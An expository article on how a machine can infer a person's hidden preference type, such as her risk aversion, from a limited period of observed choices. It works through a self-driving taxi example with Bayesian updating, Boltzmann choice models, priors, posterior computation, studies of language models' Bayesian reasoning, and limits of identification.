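# Learning a person's preferences from a limited period of observation when her type is unknown

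## The problem of watching a person first and acting for her later

Artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory all study how to learn a person's preferences by observing her. A machine watches someone make choices, works out what she probably wants, and then makes choices on her behalf. When the period of observation is limited, the machine stops watching after a set number of occasions and from then on acts alone, using only what it has learned.

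Two people in the same situation often choose differently, because they want different things or because one minds risk more than the other. A person's *type*, written θ, is the set of lasting, hidden characteristics behind her choices. The machine sees only what she does and has to infer θ from that. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) gives two examples. A network of self-driving taxis records which routes and destinations each passenger picks. An investment program manages a client's portfolio and observes the trades she makes by hand. Makers build both machines for a broad public, so each machine has to learn the type of the particular person it serves.

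### The two phases

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this arrangement. It divides the interaction between a human and a robot into a learning phase, in which the two take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts independently. In the paper's navigation experiments, the learning phase took up the first half of the available time steps. In the simplest version, only the person acts during the learning phase, while the robot watches.

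Before the machine starts watching a person, somebody has to decide which types are possible, and this set is called the *type space*. The machine also needs a *prior*, which gives a starting probability for each type, and a *choice model*, which gives the probability of each choice for a person of each type. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a car's manufacturer might set the prior.

The machine then observes the person for T periods. In each period it records the situation she faces (the *state*) and the choice she makes. After each choice it raises the probability of the types that made that choice likely and lowers the probability of the rest. The probabilities at the end of the observation window are the *posterior*. The machine then adopts a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation that may come up, and follows it.

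When the observation period ends, the machine stops receiving evidence about the person, though it can still observe its surroundings. A taxi still registers traffic and road works, but its passenger makes no more choices for it to record, and nobody tells it how satisfied she is. It therefore learns nothing about her from choosing a bad route, and its posterior over her type stays as it was at the end of period T.

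Many current systems keep learning while they act. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that watches a user's screen, offers help when it seems welcome, and keeps adjusting to whether she accepts or dismisses the offers. In a week-long study with ten participants, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its offers that people wanted with the share of wanted offers that it made) rose from 0.199 to 0.515. An assistant that learns only from accepted and rejected offers can drift towards making fewer of them, which leaves it with fewer signals to learn from. Coco therefore looks back over its records for moments when the user got stuck or kept repeating the same operation. The two-phase set-up avoids this problem when the person acts entirely for herself during the observation period, but it gives the assistant no later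 chance to correct a mistake.

The two-phase problem is worth studying even for systems like Coco, because at any moment such a system must act on the limited amount it has observed of its user. In some jobs, such as managing savings that someone will not touch for thirty years, feedback also comes too late to help.

### A passenger and two routes

In an example simplified from Capponi and colleagues, a passenger regularly takes a self-driving taxi to the same place, and there are two possible routes. Route A has a mean cost of 30 and a variance of 400, while route B has a mean cost of 35 and a variance of 100. The costs can be read as minutes. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely the outcomes spread. For instance, route A might take either 10 or 50 minutes, and route B either 25 or 45. If the two times for each route are equally likely, they give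 the means and variances above.

The passenger judges a route by its *risk-adjusted cost*:

risk-adjusted cost = mean cost + θ × variance of cost

Lower is better. Here θ is a single number that measures her aversion to risk. At θ = 0 she would consider only the average time, and the larger θ is, the longer an average time she will accept for a predictable trip. Suppose there are two possible types.

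| Passenger's type | Route A | Route B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 | 30 + 0.01 × 400 = 34 | 35 + 0.01 × 100 = 36 | A |
| θ = 0.05 | 30 + 0.05 × 400 = 50 | 35 + 0.05 × 100 = 40 | B |

The routes tie where 30 + 400θ = 35 + 100θ, which gives θ = 1/60, or about 0.0167. Passengers with a lower θ prefer A, and those with a higher θ prefer B.

In the original problem, the passenger rides along and can overrule the car at any step, for a small fixed penalty each time. In the two-phase version, she picks the route herself for the first T trips while the car records her choices, and the car picks the route on every later trip. One trip along route A rules out θ = 0.05 if she always takes the route her type prefers, but only makes that value less likely if she sometimes takes the worse route by mistake.

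*Regret* is the loss compared with acting in full knowledge of her type. Capponi and colleagues use as their benchmark a passenger who can tell the machine her risk parameter in the first period. If the car takes the passenger with θ = 0.05 along route A, she bears a risk-adjusted cost of 50 when 40 was available, a regret of 10. The opposite mistake, taking the passenger with θ = 0.01 along route B, has a regret of only 2. So when the passenger's type is uncertain, the choice of route should depend on the regret from each mistake as well as the probability of each type.

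The example involves two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. The passenger does not know whether route A will take 10 or 50 minutes today. This is *outcome risk*, which Capponi and colleagues call context-driven risk. For the car, the passenger's type is also uncertain. This is *type risk*, which they call human-driven risk. Watching her for longer can reduce type risk, but it does not make the traffic on route A more regular.

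Some of the literature uses rewards, which the machine tries to maximise, and some uses costs, which are rewards with the opposite sign and which it tries to minimise. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Someone who maximises expected utility can also dislike risk, but her dislike then comes from the shape of her utility function, in which going from 30 minutes to 50 hurts her more than going from 10 to 30. The risk-adjusted cost instead adds a penalty for the variance directly.

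### What goes into a type

Capponi and colleagues define a type as "the set of characteristics which uniquely identify the human's behavior". This definition is broad, and researchers differ in which characteristics they include.

The type θ usually contains *reward weights*, which set how much a person cares about each result of an action. A passenger, for example, may care about tolls as well as travel time. Capponi and colleagues allow any number N of such factors and give each one a weight and a risk coefficient, so θ becomes a list of 2N numbers. It can then describe someone who doesn't mind an unpredictable fare but hates an unpredictable arrival time.

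How reliably she picks what is best for her can also be part of her type. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) infer a person's rewards from T observed states and actions. They treat the reliability of her choices as a second unknown with its own prior, and note that her discount factor, or how much she values later rewards relative to earlier ones, could have a prior too. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), reliability is only partly a lasting trait, because what a user can judge well depends on the state she is in, and the assistant should infer that as well.

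A person's type includes how reliably she chooses what she wants. The machine needs to know this to interpret the record, because a careless person's choice is weaker evidence of what she wants than the same choice by a careful person. But once the machine acts for her, it has no reason to copy her slips, as a model built only to predict her would. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found in their experiments that they could determine preferences accurately even from suboptimal behaviour, and that the policies they derived served those preferences significantly better than the observed behaviour did.

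A passenger's beliefs can also affect her choice. Suppose she has θ = 0.01 but wrongly thinks that the variance of route A is 900. She scores route A at 30 + 9 = 39 and route B at 36, so she takes B and looks just like the passenger with θ = 0.05. If the type space contains only risk coefficients, the machine will attribute her choice to caution. If it also contains beliefs, the machine will need more evidence to tell whether caution or a false belief explains her choice.

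How many types to consider is a separate decision. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how artificial agents predict one another, report that most type-based methods use a discrete and usually finite list, although a continuous range of parameter values works on the same principle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) leaves the form of the utility function open and puts a prior over whole utility curves, which the machine narrows down by observing choices. Albrecht and Stone point out that a short list can often let the machine identify the person's type after only a few observations. This depends on the list containing her true type or one sufficiently like it.

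### Moods, requests and averages

A person's type is supposed to last, but many of the things that shape her choices are temporary. The passenger with θ = 0.01 may take route B one morning because she has a flight to catch and cannot risk the 50 minutes. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unasked, represents each user's long-term tendencies as a vector and describes the current activity, recent interactions and time or place separately. In the taxi example, the flight belongs in the state and the 0.01 belongs in θ. This works as long as the machine can detect the flight. Otherwise, it will take her choice that morning as a sign that she is generally cautious, and a short observation period may include too few ordinary mornings to correct the mistake.

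Unlike a lasting preference, a request such as "Take me to the station" settles the destination of one trip and lapses on arrival. Researchers have studied assistants that must guess a person's current goal, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as the special case of their model in which θ encodes a particular goal state. The same mathematics applies, but knowing that she wanted to go to the station on Tuesday is little help in predicting where she will want to go on Wednesday. Her dislike of unpredictable journeys, however, should apply on both days.

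A type describes one person, not the average of a group, so data about other people belong in the prior. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, an older conference paper put online in 2013, Chajewska and Koller objected that traditional decision theory required someone to acquire a user's entire utility function and had no way to use experience with other users. They proposed treating her utilities as random variables, which gives the machine a probability distribution to start from. If half of all passengers have θ = 0.01 and half have θ = 0.05, a sensible prior for a newcomer gives each value a probability of 0.5. The group's average is 0.03, but no passenger has that type.

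### The assumption that the type stays fixed

The scheme depends on θ staying constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this in by calling θ a set of "static reward parameters", which is drawn at random once, at the start, while the state of the world keeps changing. Because θ is constant, all the choices in the window are evidence about the same thing, and the machine can combine them. It can also use what it learned after the window ends, in situations it never saw her face. This second use demands more of the assumption, since a passenger's tolerance for delay on the way to work may be a poor guide to her tolerance on the way to a hospital.

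Albrecht and Stone note that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the complexity of tracking changes, and that more methods now allow some change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the person's preference differ in every round, but it requires the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. It also proves that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

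This relaxation does not rescue the two-phase machine. In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human moves first in every round, so the assistant always has a new signal to respond to, whereas the two-phase machine gets none after its observation window closes. If the passenger's θ moves from 0.01 to 0.05 a month later, the car will keep taking route A, at a regret of 10 a trip, and its records will not show the change. The reactive case is also a worry, since *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* allows that preferences may change as a user interacts with the assistant. For example, being driven by a machine for a year might change what someone will put up with.

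### Where the idea comes from

Types entered the literature through game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) studied games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. A player's best move then depends on what he thinks the other player wants, on what he thinks the other thinks he wants, and so on without end. Harsanyi ended this regress by supposing that chance gives each player a list of attributes, covering his payoffs and his beliefs. Each player sees only his own list, but everyone knows the probabilities with which chance assigns the lists. He wrote that one can picture the players as drawn at random from hypothetical populations of individuals of different types. In a footnote he mentioned the taxi's difficulty, that the others may know a player prefers more money to less and still not know how much risk he would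 take to get it.

Harsanyi was interested in how people with such probabilities would play. Some thirty years later, computer scientists took up the separate question of how a machine might get these probabilities from someone's behaviour, under the name of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function, and the inverse problem is to find the reward function from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three methods, one of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a difficulty that has never gone away. They chose among the candidates by rules of thumb.

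In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001), Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit used probabilities to make that choice. As Albrecht and Stone describe the method, each stretch of observed play yields linear constraints on what the person's utilities can be. In the taxi example, if the passenger never errs and takes route A, then 30 + 400θ can be no more than 35 + 100θ, so θ is at most 1/60. The machine then conditions a prior over utility functions on the observed actions and draws one function from the resulting distribution. This is already close to the first phase of the modern problem.

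The second phase came from *apprenticeship learning*, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm could perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by her own reward function, even if it never recovered that function. This is possible in the taxi example because the car only has to know whether the passenger falls above or below 1/60 to choose between routes A and B.

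In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues brought these strands together in a game where a human and a robot share one reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. They reasoned that a robot that learns from someone's mornings that she wants coffee should want her to have it, rather than want coffee itself. They described apprenticeship learning as the two-phase case of this game, in which the robot first watches the human and then acts for her. They also proved that in the second phase, deployment, the robot does best to act on the *mean type*, the average of θ under its posterior. A year later, Capponi and colleagues extended the model to a person who may dislike uncertain outcomes and a machine that may dislike being wrong about the person, and compared the regret of several strategies in a simulated taxi. The 2016 model is the special case of theirs in which neither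 the person nor the machine is averse to risk.

Researchers now usually call the 2016 framework *assistance games*. Most work since then has studied the interactive form, where the person stays involved throughout. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the repeated version. Over many rounds, these algorithms earn at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

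## Turning observed choices into probabilities over types

After each trip in the observation window, the car uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the choice model and update its probabilities over the passenger's possible types.

### The update

Let P(θ) be the prior probability of a type, s₁ the situation on the first trip and c₁ the passenger's choice. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | c₁) = P(θ) × P(c₁ | s₁, θ) ÷ [the sum of P(θ′) × P(c₁ | s₁, θ′) over every type θ′]

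The sum at the end makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every type, so it has no effect on how the types compare, and most authors leave it out and write ∝, "proportional to". For the second trip, the posterior from the first trip serves as the prior. Repeating this for T trips gives

P(θ | c₁, …, c_T) ∝ P(θ) × P(c₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(c_T | s_T, θ)

or, in words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of the choice probabilities. The order of the choices makes no difference.

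Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that once the type and the situation are known, earlier choices don't help predict the next one. A passenger who takes route B today because she is bored with route A breaks this assumption. The formula also assumes that her type affects the record only through her choices, so that traffic, for example, is no heavier for cautious passengers. As *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out, the probabilities of the situations then appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

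### Boltzmann choice

In the simplest choice model, the passenger always takes the best route for her type. Ties aside, each choice then has probability 1 or 0, so a single mistake gives her true type a probability of zero. Later evidence cannot undo this, because zero times anything is zero.

Most researchers instead use *Boltzmann choice*, in which better options are more likely but worse ones remain possible. If V(a, θ) is the value of option a to a person of type θ, then

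P(a | θ) = exp(β × V(a, θ)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × V(b, θ)) over every option b]

In the taxi example, V is the negative of the risk-adjusted cost. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in V between them. At β = 0.5, each additional two minutes of gap multiplies those odds by about 2.7. So a person often chooses the worse option when the gap is small but seldom does when it is large.

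At β = 0, all options are equally likely whatever her type, so the posterior stays equal to the prior however long the machine watches. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best option goes to 1 and the model becomes the all-or-nothing one. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the probabilities the same.

Many choices also affect what a person can do later. For these, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses the standard version of the formula, where V is the *Q-value*. This is the expected total reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The paper describes β as the confidence in the demonstrator's optimality, so a worse choice counts as a mistake.

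Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how the two fields infer preferences, describes a model in which a person always chooses what is best for her, but some of the factors she considers are hidden from the observer. These factors add a random amount to the value of each option. If the amounts follow a bell-like curve called the type I extreme value distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choice. In this model, a passenger with θ = 0.01 who takes route B may have had a good reason that the car could not detect.

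Both accounts lead to the same posterior. They differ over what the car should do next, since it should not repeat her mistakes but might do well to repeat a choice she had a good reason for. The fitted β can also reflect systematic behaviour that the preference model cannot express. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) analysed portfolio choices from four studies and found that the estimated noise partly absorbed such behaviour. A low β is therefore weak evidence that someone is careless.

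### One trip and two trips

Suppose β = 0.5 and each type has a prior probability of 0.5. For the passenger with θ = 0.01, route A is better by 2, so she takes A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. For the passenger with θ = 0.05, route B is better by 10, so she takes B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−5)) = 0.993 and A with probability 0.007.

Suppose the car sees her choose B. The probability of θ = 0.05 rises from 0.5 to

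0.5 × 0.993 ÷ (0.5 × 0.993 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.79

A second choice of B raises it to 0.93. If she had chosen A on the first trip instead, the probability of θ = 0.01 would have risen to 0.731 ÷ (0.731 + 0.007) = 0.99, so the car would have learned more from one choice of A than from two choices of B.

This is because the two passengers lose different amounts by making a mistake. The tolerant passenger loses only 2 by taking B, so she takes it on more than a quarter of her trips. The cautious passenger would lose 10 by taking A and almost never does. A B therefore favours θ = 0.05 by only 3.7 to 1, while an A favours θ = 0.01 by 109 to 1. After one A, it would take four Bs to make θ = 0.05 the more probable type.

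These figures depend heavily on β, which somebody has to set or estimate:

| β | Probability of θ = 0.05 after one B | Probability of θ = 0.01 after one A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 |

### Why Boltzmann choice can mislead about risk

In the taxi example, the more a passenger dislikes risk, the less likely she is to take the risky route. This relationship needs checking in other cases, because it can fail for the utility functions that economists most often use to describe attitudes to risk.

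Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show this with a small gamble. A person can take $5 for sure, or a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Her utility for m dollars is m^(1−ω) ÷ (1−ω), or log m when ω = 1, where ω measures her risk aversion and serves as θ. She prefers the gamble if ω is below about 0.185 and the $5 if ω is higher. The table gives the probability that she takes the gamble under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, and her *certainty equivalent* for the gamble, which is the sure amount that she finds exactly as good.

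| ω | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 0.870 |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 0.245 |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 0.220 |
| 1.15 | $1.37 | 0.245 |
| 2 | $1.11 | 0.331 |

The probability of taking the gamble falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises. People with ω = 0.5 and ω = 1.15 take the gamble equally often, so no number of observed choices between these two options can tell them apart. If the machine starts with even odds on ω = 0.75 and ω = 2 and sees the person take the gamble, it raises the probability of ω = 2 to 0.60, wrongly treating a risky choice as evidence that she dislikes risk.

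The cause is the scale of the utilities. As ω grows, this formula pushes the utilities of all amounts above $1 towards zero, so the difference between the two options shrinks. The noise in Boltzmann choice stays the same size and comes to outweigh that difference. At ω = 2, the gamble is worth only $1.11 to her and the alternative is $5, yet the model predicts that she takes the gamble a third of the time.

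Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the probability of taking the riskier option falls steadily with risk aversion if and only if the difference in utility between the options does. For the utility function above and the other standard one (constant absolute risk aversion), this condition fails for every pair of gambles on which people with different risk aversion disagree. Scaling up all the payments in the example makes the problem worse, because the turning point moves down from 0.75 towards the value of ω at which people switch to the sure amount. The taxi example avoids this problem because the value of route A minus that of route B is 5 − 300θ, which always falls as θ rises.

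Their remedy is to put the randomness on the risk parameter. On each occasion the person's ω shifts by a random amount, and she then takes whatever is best for the shifted value. She takes the gamble whenever her shifted ω is below 0.185, and the higher her usual ω, the less often that happens. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve) with precision λ,

P(gamble) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (0.185 − ω)))

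With λ = 2.5, people with ω of 0.5, 1.15 and 2 take the gamble with probabilities of 0.31, 0.08 and 0.01. The remedy makes no difference for the taxi's two routes, because the gap of 5 − 300θ equals 300 × (1/60 − θ). Boltzmann choice with β = 0.5 therefore gives the same probabilities as randomness on θ with λ = 150.

A drawback of this remedy is that it gives zero probability to any option that is worse than the other for every possible ω, though people do sometimes choose such options. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a small chance that the person does the opposite of what she intended. They fitted both models to 7,928 choices between gambles by 253 Danish adults. The estimated average ω was 0.66 with randomness on utility and 0.75 with randomness on ω. The standard method's error was largest for the most risk-averse fifth, for whom the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

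In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) accept the criticism but argue that it sometimes requires a steady fall where there is no clear reason to expect one. They show that some commonly used models pass a relaxed version of the test, including one that assumes constant absolute risk aversion and adds the noise to certainty equivalents. If the gamble above is scored by its certainty equivalent, with values in dollars and β = 1, the probability of taking it falls as it should, from 0.10 at ω = 0.5 to 0.02 at ω = 2.

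Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, find that the problem arises only under restrictive assumptions about the noise. If researchers estimate the size of the noise together with risk aversion, that estimate can absorb the change in scale. Distortions appear when researchers force one noise level onto tasks with different scales. This finding helps an economist with thousands of choices more than a machine with a short observation window, which may have to fix one β in advance for all types. The machine should express values in a unit that means the same for every type, such as dollars or minutes, or model the randomness as variation in the risk parameter.

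### Where priors come from

With few observations, the prior matters a lot. Suppose one passenger in ten has θ = 0.05. At β = 0.5, one choice of B raises the probability of that type to 0.29, a second to 0.60 and a third to 0.85.

Data on earlier users are the most direct source of such a figure, but their choices need correcting for noise. If 40 per cent of new passengers take route B on their first trip, fewer than 40 per cent are cautious, because tolerant passengers also take B on 27 per cent of their trips. The share p of cautious passengers must satisfy 0.993p + 0.269(1 − p) = 0.40, which gives p = 0.18. In this approach, called *empirical Bayes*, statisticians choose the prior that best accounts for what earlier people did and apply it to the next person.

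Rawat and Rust describe how researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used the result to improve recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A taxi company can use an estimate of what travellers want in general to decide where to centre its prior, but it would need repeated choices by the same individuals to learn how widely people differ.

A company can also sort its earlier users into clusters and estimate how each cluster tends to choose. The clusters then become the types, and their shares of the population become the prior. This requires plenty of earlier data on the same kinds of choice, which a new service doesn't have.

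Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) use a language model to avoid this problem in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*. They write a dictionary of *personas*, short profiles of imaginary people, and have the model estimate in advance how likely each persona is to give each answer to each question. A new user's type is the persona she matches. When she answers a question, the system multiplies each persona's probability by the stored probability that the persona would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To predict her next answer, it averages the personas' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. If data on earlier users exist, empirical Bayes can adjust the starting probabilities.

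In this scheme, the language model supplies both the list of types and the choice model. If its model of retired farmers, for example, is a stereotype, the system will misinterpret a real retired farmer's answers even if the starting weights are right.

### Computing the posterior

With a short list of types, the machine can compute the posterior exactly. For each type, it works out the value of every option, turns the values into choice probabilities, and multiplies the prior by the probabilities of the choices it saw. It then divides each result by the sum of the results for all types. This calculation becomes impractical as types grow more detailed. If a type consists of four preferences with five possible strengths each, there are 625 types, and with eight preferences there are 390,625. If preferences lie on a continuous scale, the types can't all be listed.

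In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir showed how to get a probability distribution over reward functions by combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions. They drew samples with a *Markov chain*, a random walk through the possible types. At each step the program proposes a move to another type and scores both types by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that type. It always moves to a higher-scoring type, and moves to a lower-scoring one with probability equal to the new score divided by the current score. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each type equals that type's posterior probability.

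In the taxi example, after one choice of B, the type θ = 0.05 has a score 3.7 times that of θ = 0.01. A walk that always proposes the other type therefore moves from 0.01 to 0.05 on every attempt but moves back on only 27 per cent of attempts, so it spends 79 per cent of its time at 0.05. This matches the exact answer without requiring the program to add up the scores of all types.

The trouble is the cost of each step. When choices have later consequences, the Q-values depend on the best plan for the proposed type, so the program has to solve a whole planning problem before it can score the proposal. A walk may need many thousands of steps. Bajgar and colleagues trace several attempts to reduce this burden, and the most useful idea was to work backwards from Q-values to rewards. Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but the reverse takes one subtraction:

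reward of an action = its Q-value − γ × the expected Q-value of the best action afterwards

where γ is the discount factor. Similarly, if the quickest trip from one junction takes 20 minutes, and the quickest trip from the next junction along it takes 15, the street between them takes 5.

*Variational* methods assume that the posterior has a simple shape, such as a bell curve, and adjust its centre and width until it fits as well as possible. This is much faster than a random walk, but the assumed shape limits how accurate the answer can be. According to Bajgar and colleagues, the first such method for this problem, from 2021, kept only a single best estimate of the Q-values, which made its estimates of the person's rewards look far more certain than the evidence justified.

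Their own 2026 method combines the two ideas. A neural network takes a situation and an action and predicts a mean and a spread for the Q-value. It also places each pair on an internal map, where nearby pairs get correlated Q-values. The program uses these predictions to estimate how probable the person's observed actions were under Boltzmann choice. It then subtracts, as above, to get a distribution over rewards. This step is approximate because the largest of several normally distributed quantities is not itself normally distributed. The program then adjusts the network to make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty for moving the rewards too far from the prior. The method worked on small grid worlds, a simulated Moon landing, highway driving and two Atari games, and it is the first of its kind to learn from raw pixels.

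Some recent assistants keep a short list of types but write each one as a sentence. HyperTrace, a system by Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), keeps five hypotheses about a user, such as that she prefers concise implementation details. For each hypothesis, a language model scores how much a user who fits it would like each of several replies. A fixed Boltzmann formula turns the scores into choice probabilities, and the system reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the user's actual choice. It also replaces duplicates and hypotheses that have lost support.

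On conversations with 50 real users, HyperTrace predicted which reply a user would choose with 61 per cent accuracy after 20 turns. The best competing method, which kept one running summary of the user's preferences, reached 54 per cent. With 50 simulated users, the figures were 38 and 30 per cent.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

HyperTrace has the language model score the replies, then updates the probabilities with a formula. Most assistants leave everything to the language model, which reads the user's past choices and makes a recommendation. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how close this approach comes to Bayes' rule.

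Researchers created 624 simulated users, each with fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one and then learned which the user had chosen. After every round, they tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. For comparison, they built an exact Bayesian assistant, which started with equal probabilities for all 624 types and, after each choice, ruled out those that would have chosen differently.

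| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small model the researchers studied more closely, stayed at 37 per cent accuracy throughout, and extending the exchange to 30 rounds did not help. Even when the researchers described the exact assistant's posterior to it in words, its recommendations were right only 38 per cent of the time, so working out what the user wanted was not its only difficulty. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study left open how models trained to reason step by step would do.

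Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma further on example conversations. One version learned to copy the exact assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. Another learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. The first version reached 76 per cent after five rounds and the second only 61. Wrong answers alone do not explain the benefit, since a third version, trained on correct answers with random errors mixed in, reached just 45 per cent. The exact assistant's guesses are reasonable given the evidence so far, whereas the oracle's answers depend on knowledge the model cannot have yet. The skill also carried over to new tasks. On hotels, the first version scored 66 per cent, the oracle-trained one 53 and the original Gemma 37.

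The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users. Accuracy fell for every assistant because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The Bayesian-trained models did better than the exact assistant with these users, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that language models handle noise better. Another likely reason is that the exact assistant's choice model in effect sets β to infinity, so one inconsistent choice can permanently rule out a person's true type. An assistant with a finite β would be a fairer test of Bayes' rule.

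A model could match the exact assistant's recommendations without working out the user's type. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same Gemma models do work it out. The Bayesian-trained version made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84 per cent of the time, and the oracle-trained version 69 per cent. The researchers then trained *probes*, simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, to recover its prior and posterior over the user's preferences. The probes recovered both from the middle layers of the two trained models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one, but not from the original model.

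To see whether the models used this information, the researchers overwrote part of their internal activity with a pattern representing a different preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when Bayes' rule required it. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 on this test. The oracle-trained model scored 0.52, close to chance, so it seems to make little use of that information.

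In a last experiment, the researchers calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs about the user that their probes had read from each model. This raised agreement with the exact assistant by 9 points for the oracle-trained model, to 78 per cent, but by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained one, to 86. The Bayesian-trained model was thus already using nearly all the information the probes could find, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs about the user.

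## What a limited period of observation can and cannot settle

At the end of the observation window, the car may still be unable to determine the passenger's type for two reasons. It may have observed too few trips, in which case a longer window would help. Or the remaining types may all lead to the same choices in the situations it has observed, in which case observing more of the same situations would not help. The second problem is a failure of *identification*. Data of a given kind identify a person's type if an unlimited amount would be enough to determine it.

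Suppose the passenger never makes a mistake and takes route A every day. The car learns on the first trip that her θ is at most 1/60. It learns nothing more from later trips, because a passenger with θ = 0 and one with θ = 0.016 would both take route A every time. The remaining uncertainty does no harm while the car only chooses between A and B. But if a third route opens with a mean of 27 and a variance of 625, the passenger with θ = 0 should take it and the one with θ = 0.016 should stay on A.

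A passenger's preferences are easier to infer if she occasionally makes mistakes. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 0.5, a passenger who takes route A on 73.1 per cent of trips must prefer it by 2, so θ = 0.01. This inference requires a known β, because the frequency depends on β multiplied by the strength of her preference for A. A passenger with θ = 0 and β = 0.2 prefers A by 5 but chooses less carefully, so she also takes it on 73.1 per cent of trips. Choices between these two routes alone cannot distinguish the two passengers.

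### Different rewards, identical behaviour

When choices have later consequences, the same problem affects whole reward functions. As Rawat and Rust explain, the ratio between two choice probabilities reveals only the difference between two Q-values, never the Q-values themselves. This leaves room to change the rewards without changing any choice. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

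r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of h in the next state) − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In effect, this pays the person an advance for moving to a state and collects it again when she leaves, so her behaviour stays the same.

For example, suppose route B crosses a bridge. One reward function includes only the passenger's usual risk-adjusted cost. Another adds a bonus of 5 for turning onto the approach road and a penalty of 5 for leaving the bridge at the far end. Without discounting, the bonus and penalty cancel on every trip, so no record of trips can distinguish the two functions. Then roadworks divert the approach road into a tunnel that takes just as long. The bonus still applies, but the penalty no longer does. For the passenger with θ = 0.01, the second function now puts the cost of route B at 31 instead of 36. A car using this function takes route B, although route A, at 34,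 is better for her.

A perfect fit to past behaviour is weak evidence that a reward function is right. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. That function reproduces her behaviour exactly, regardless of what she wants.

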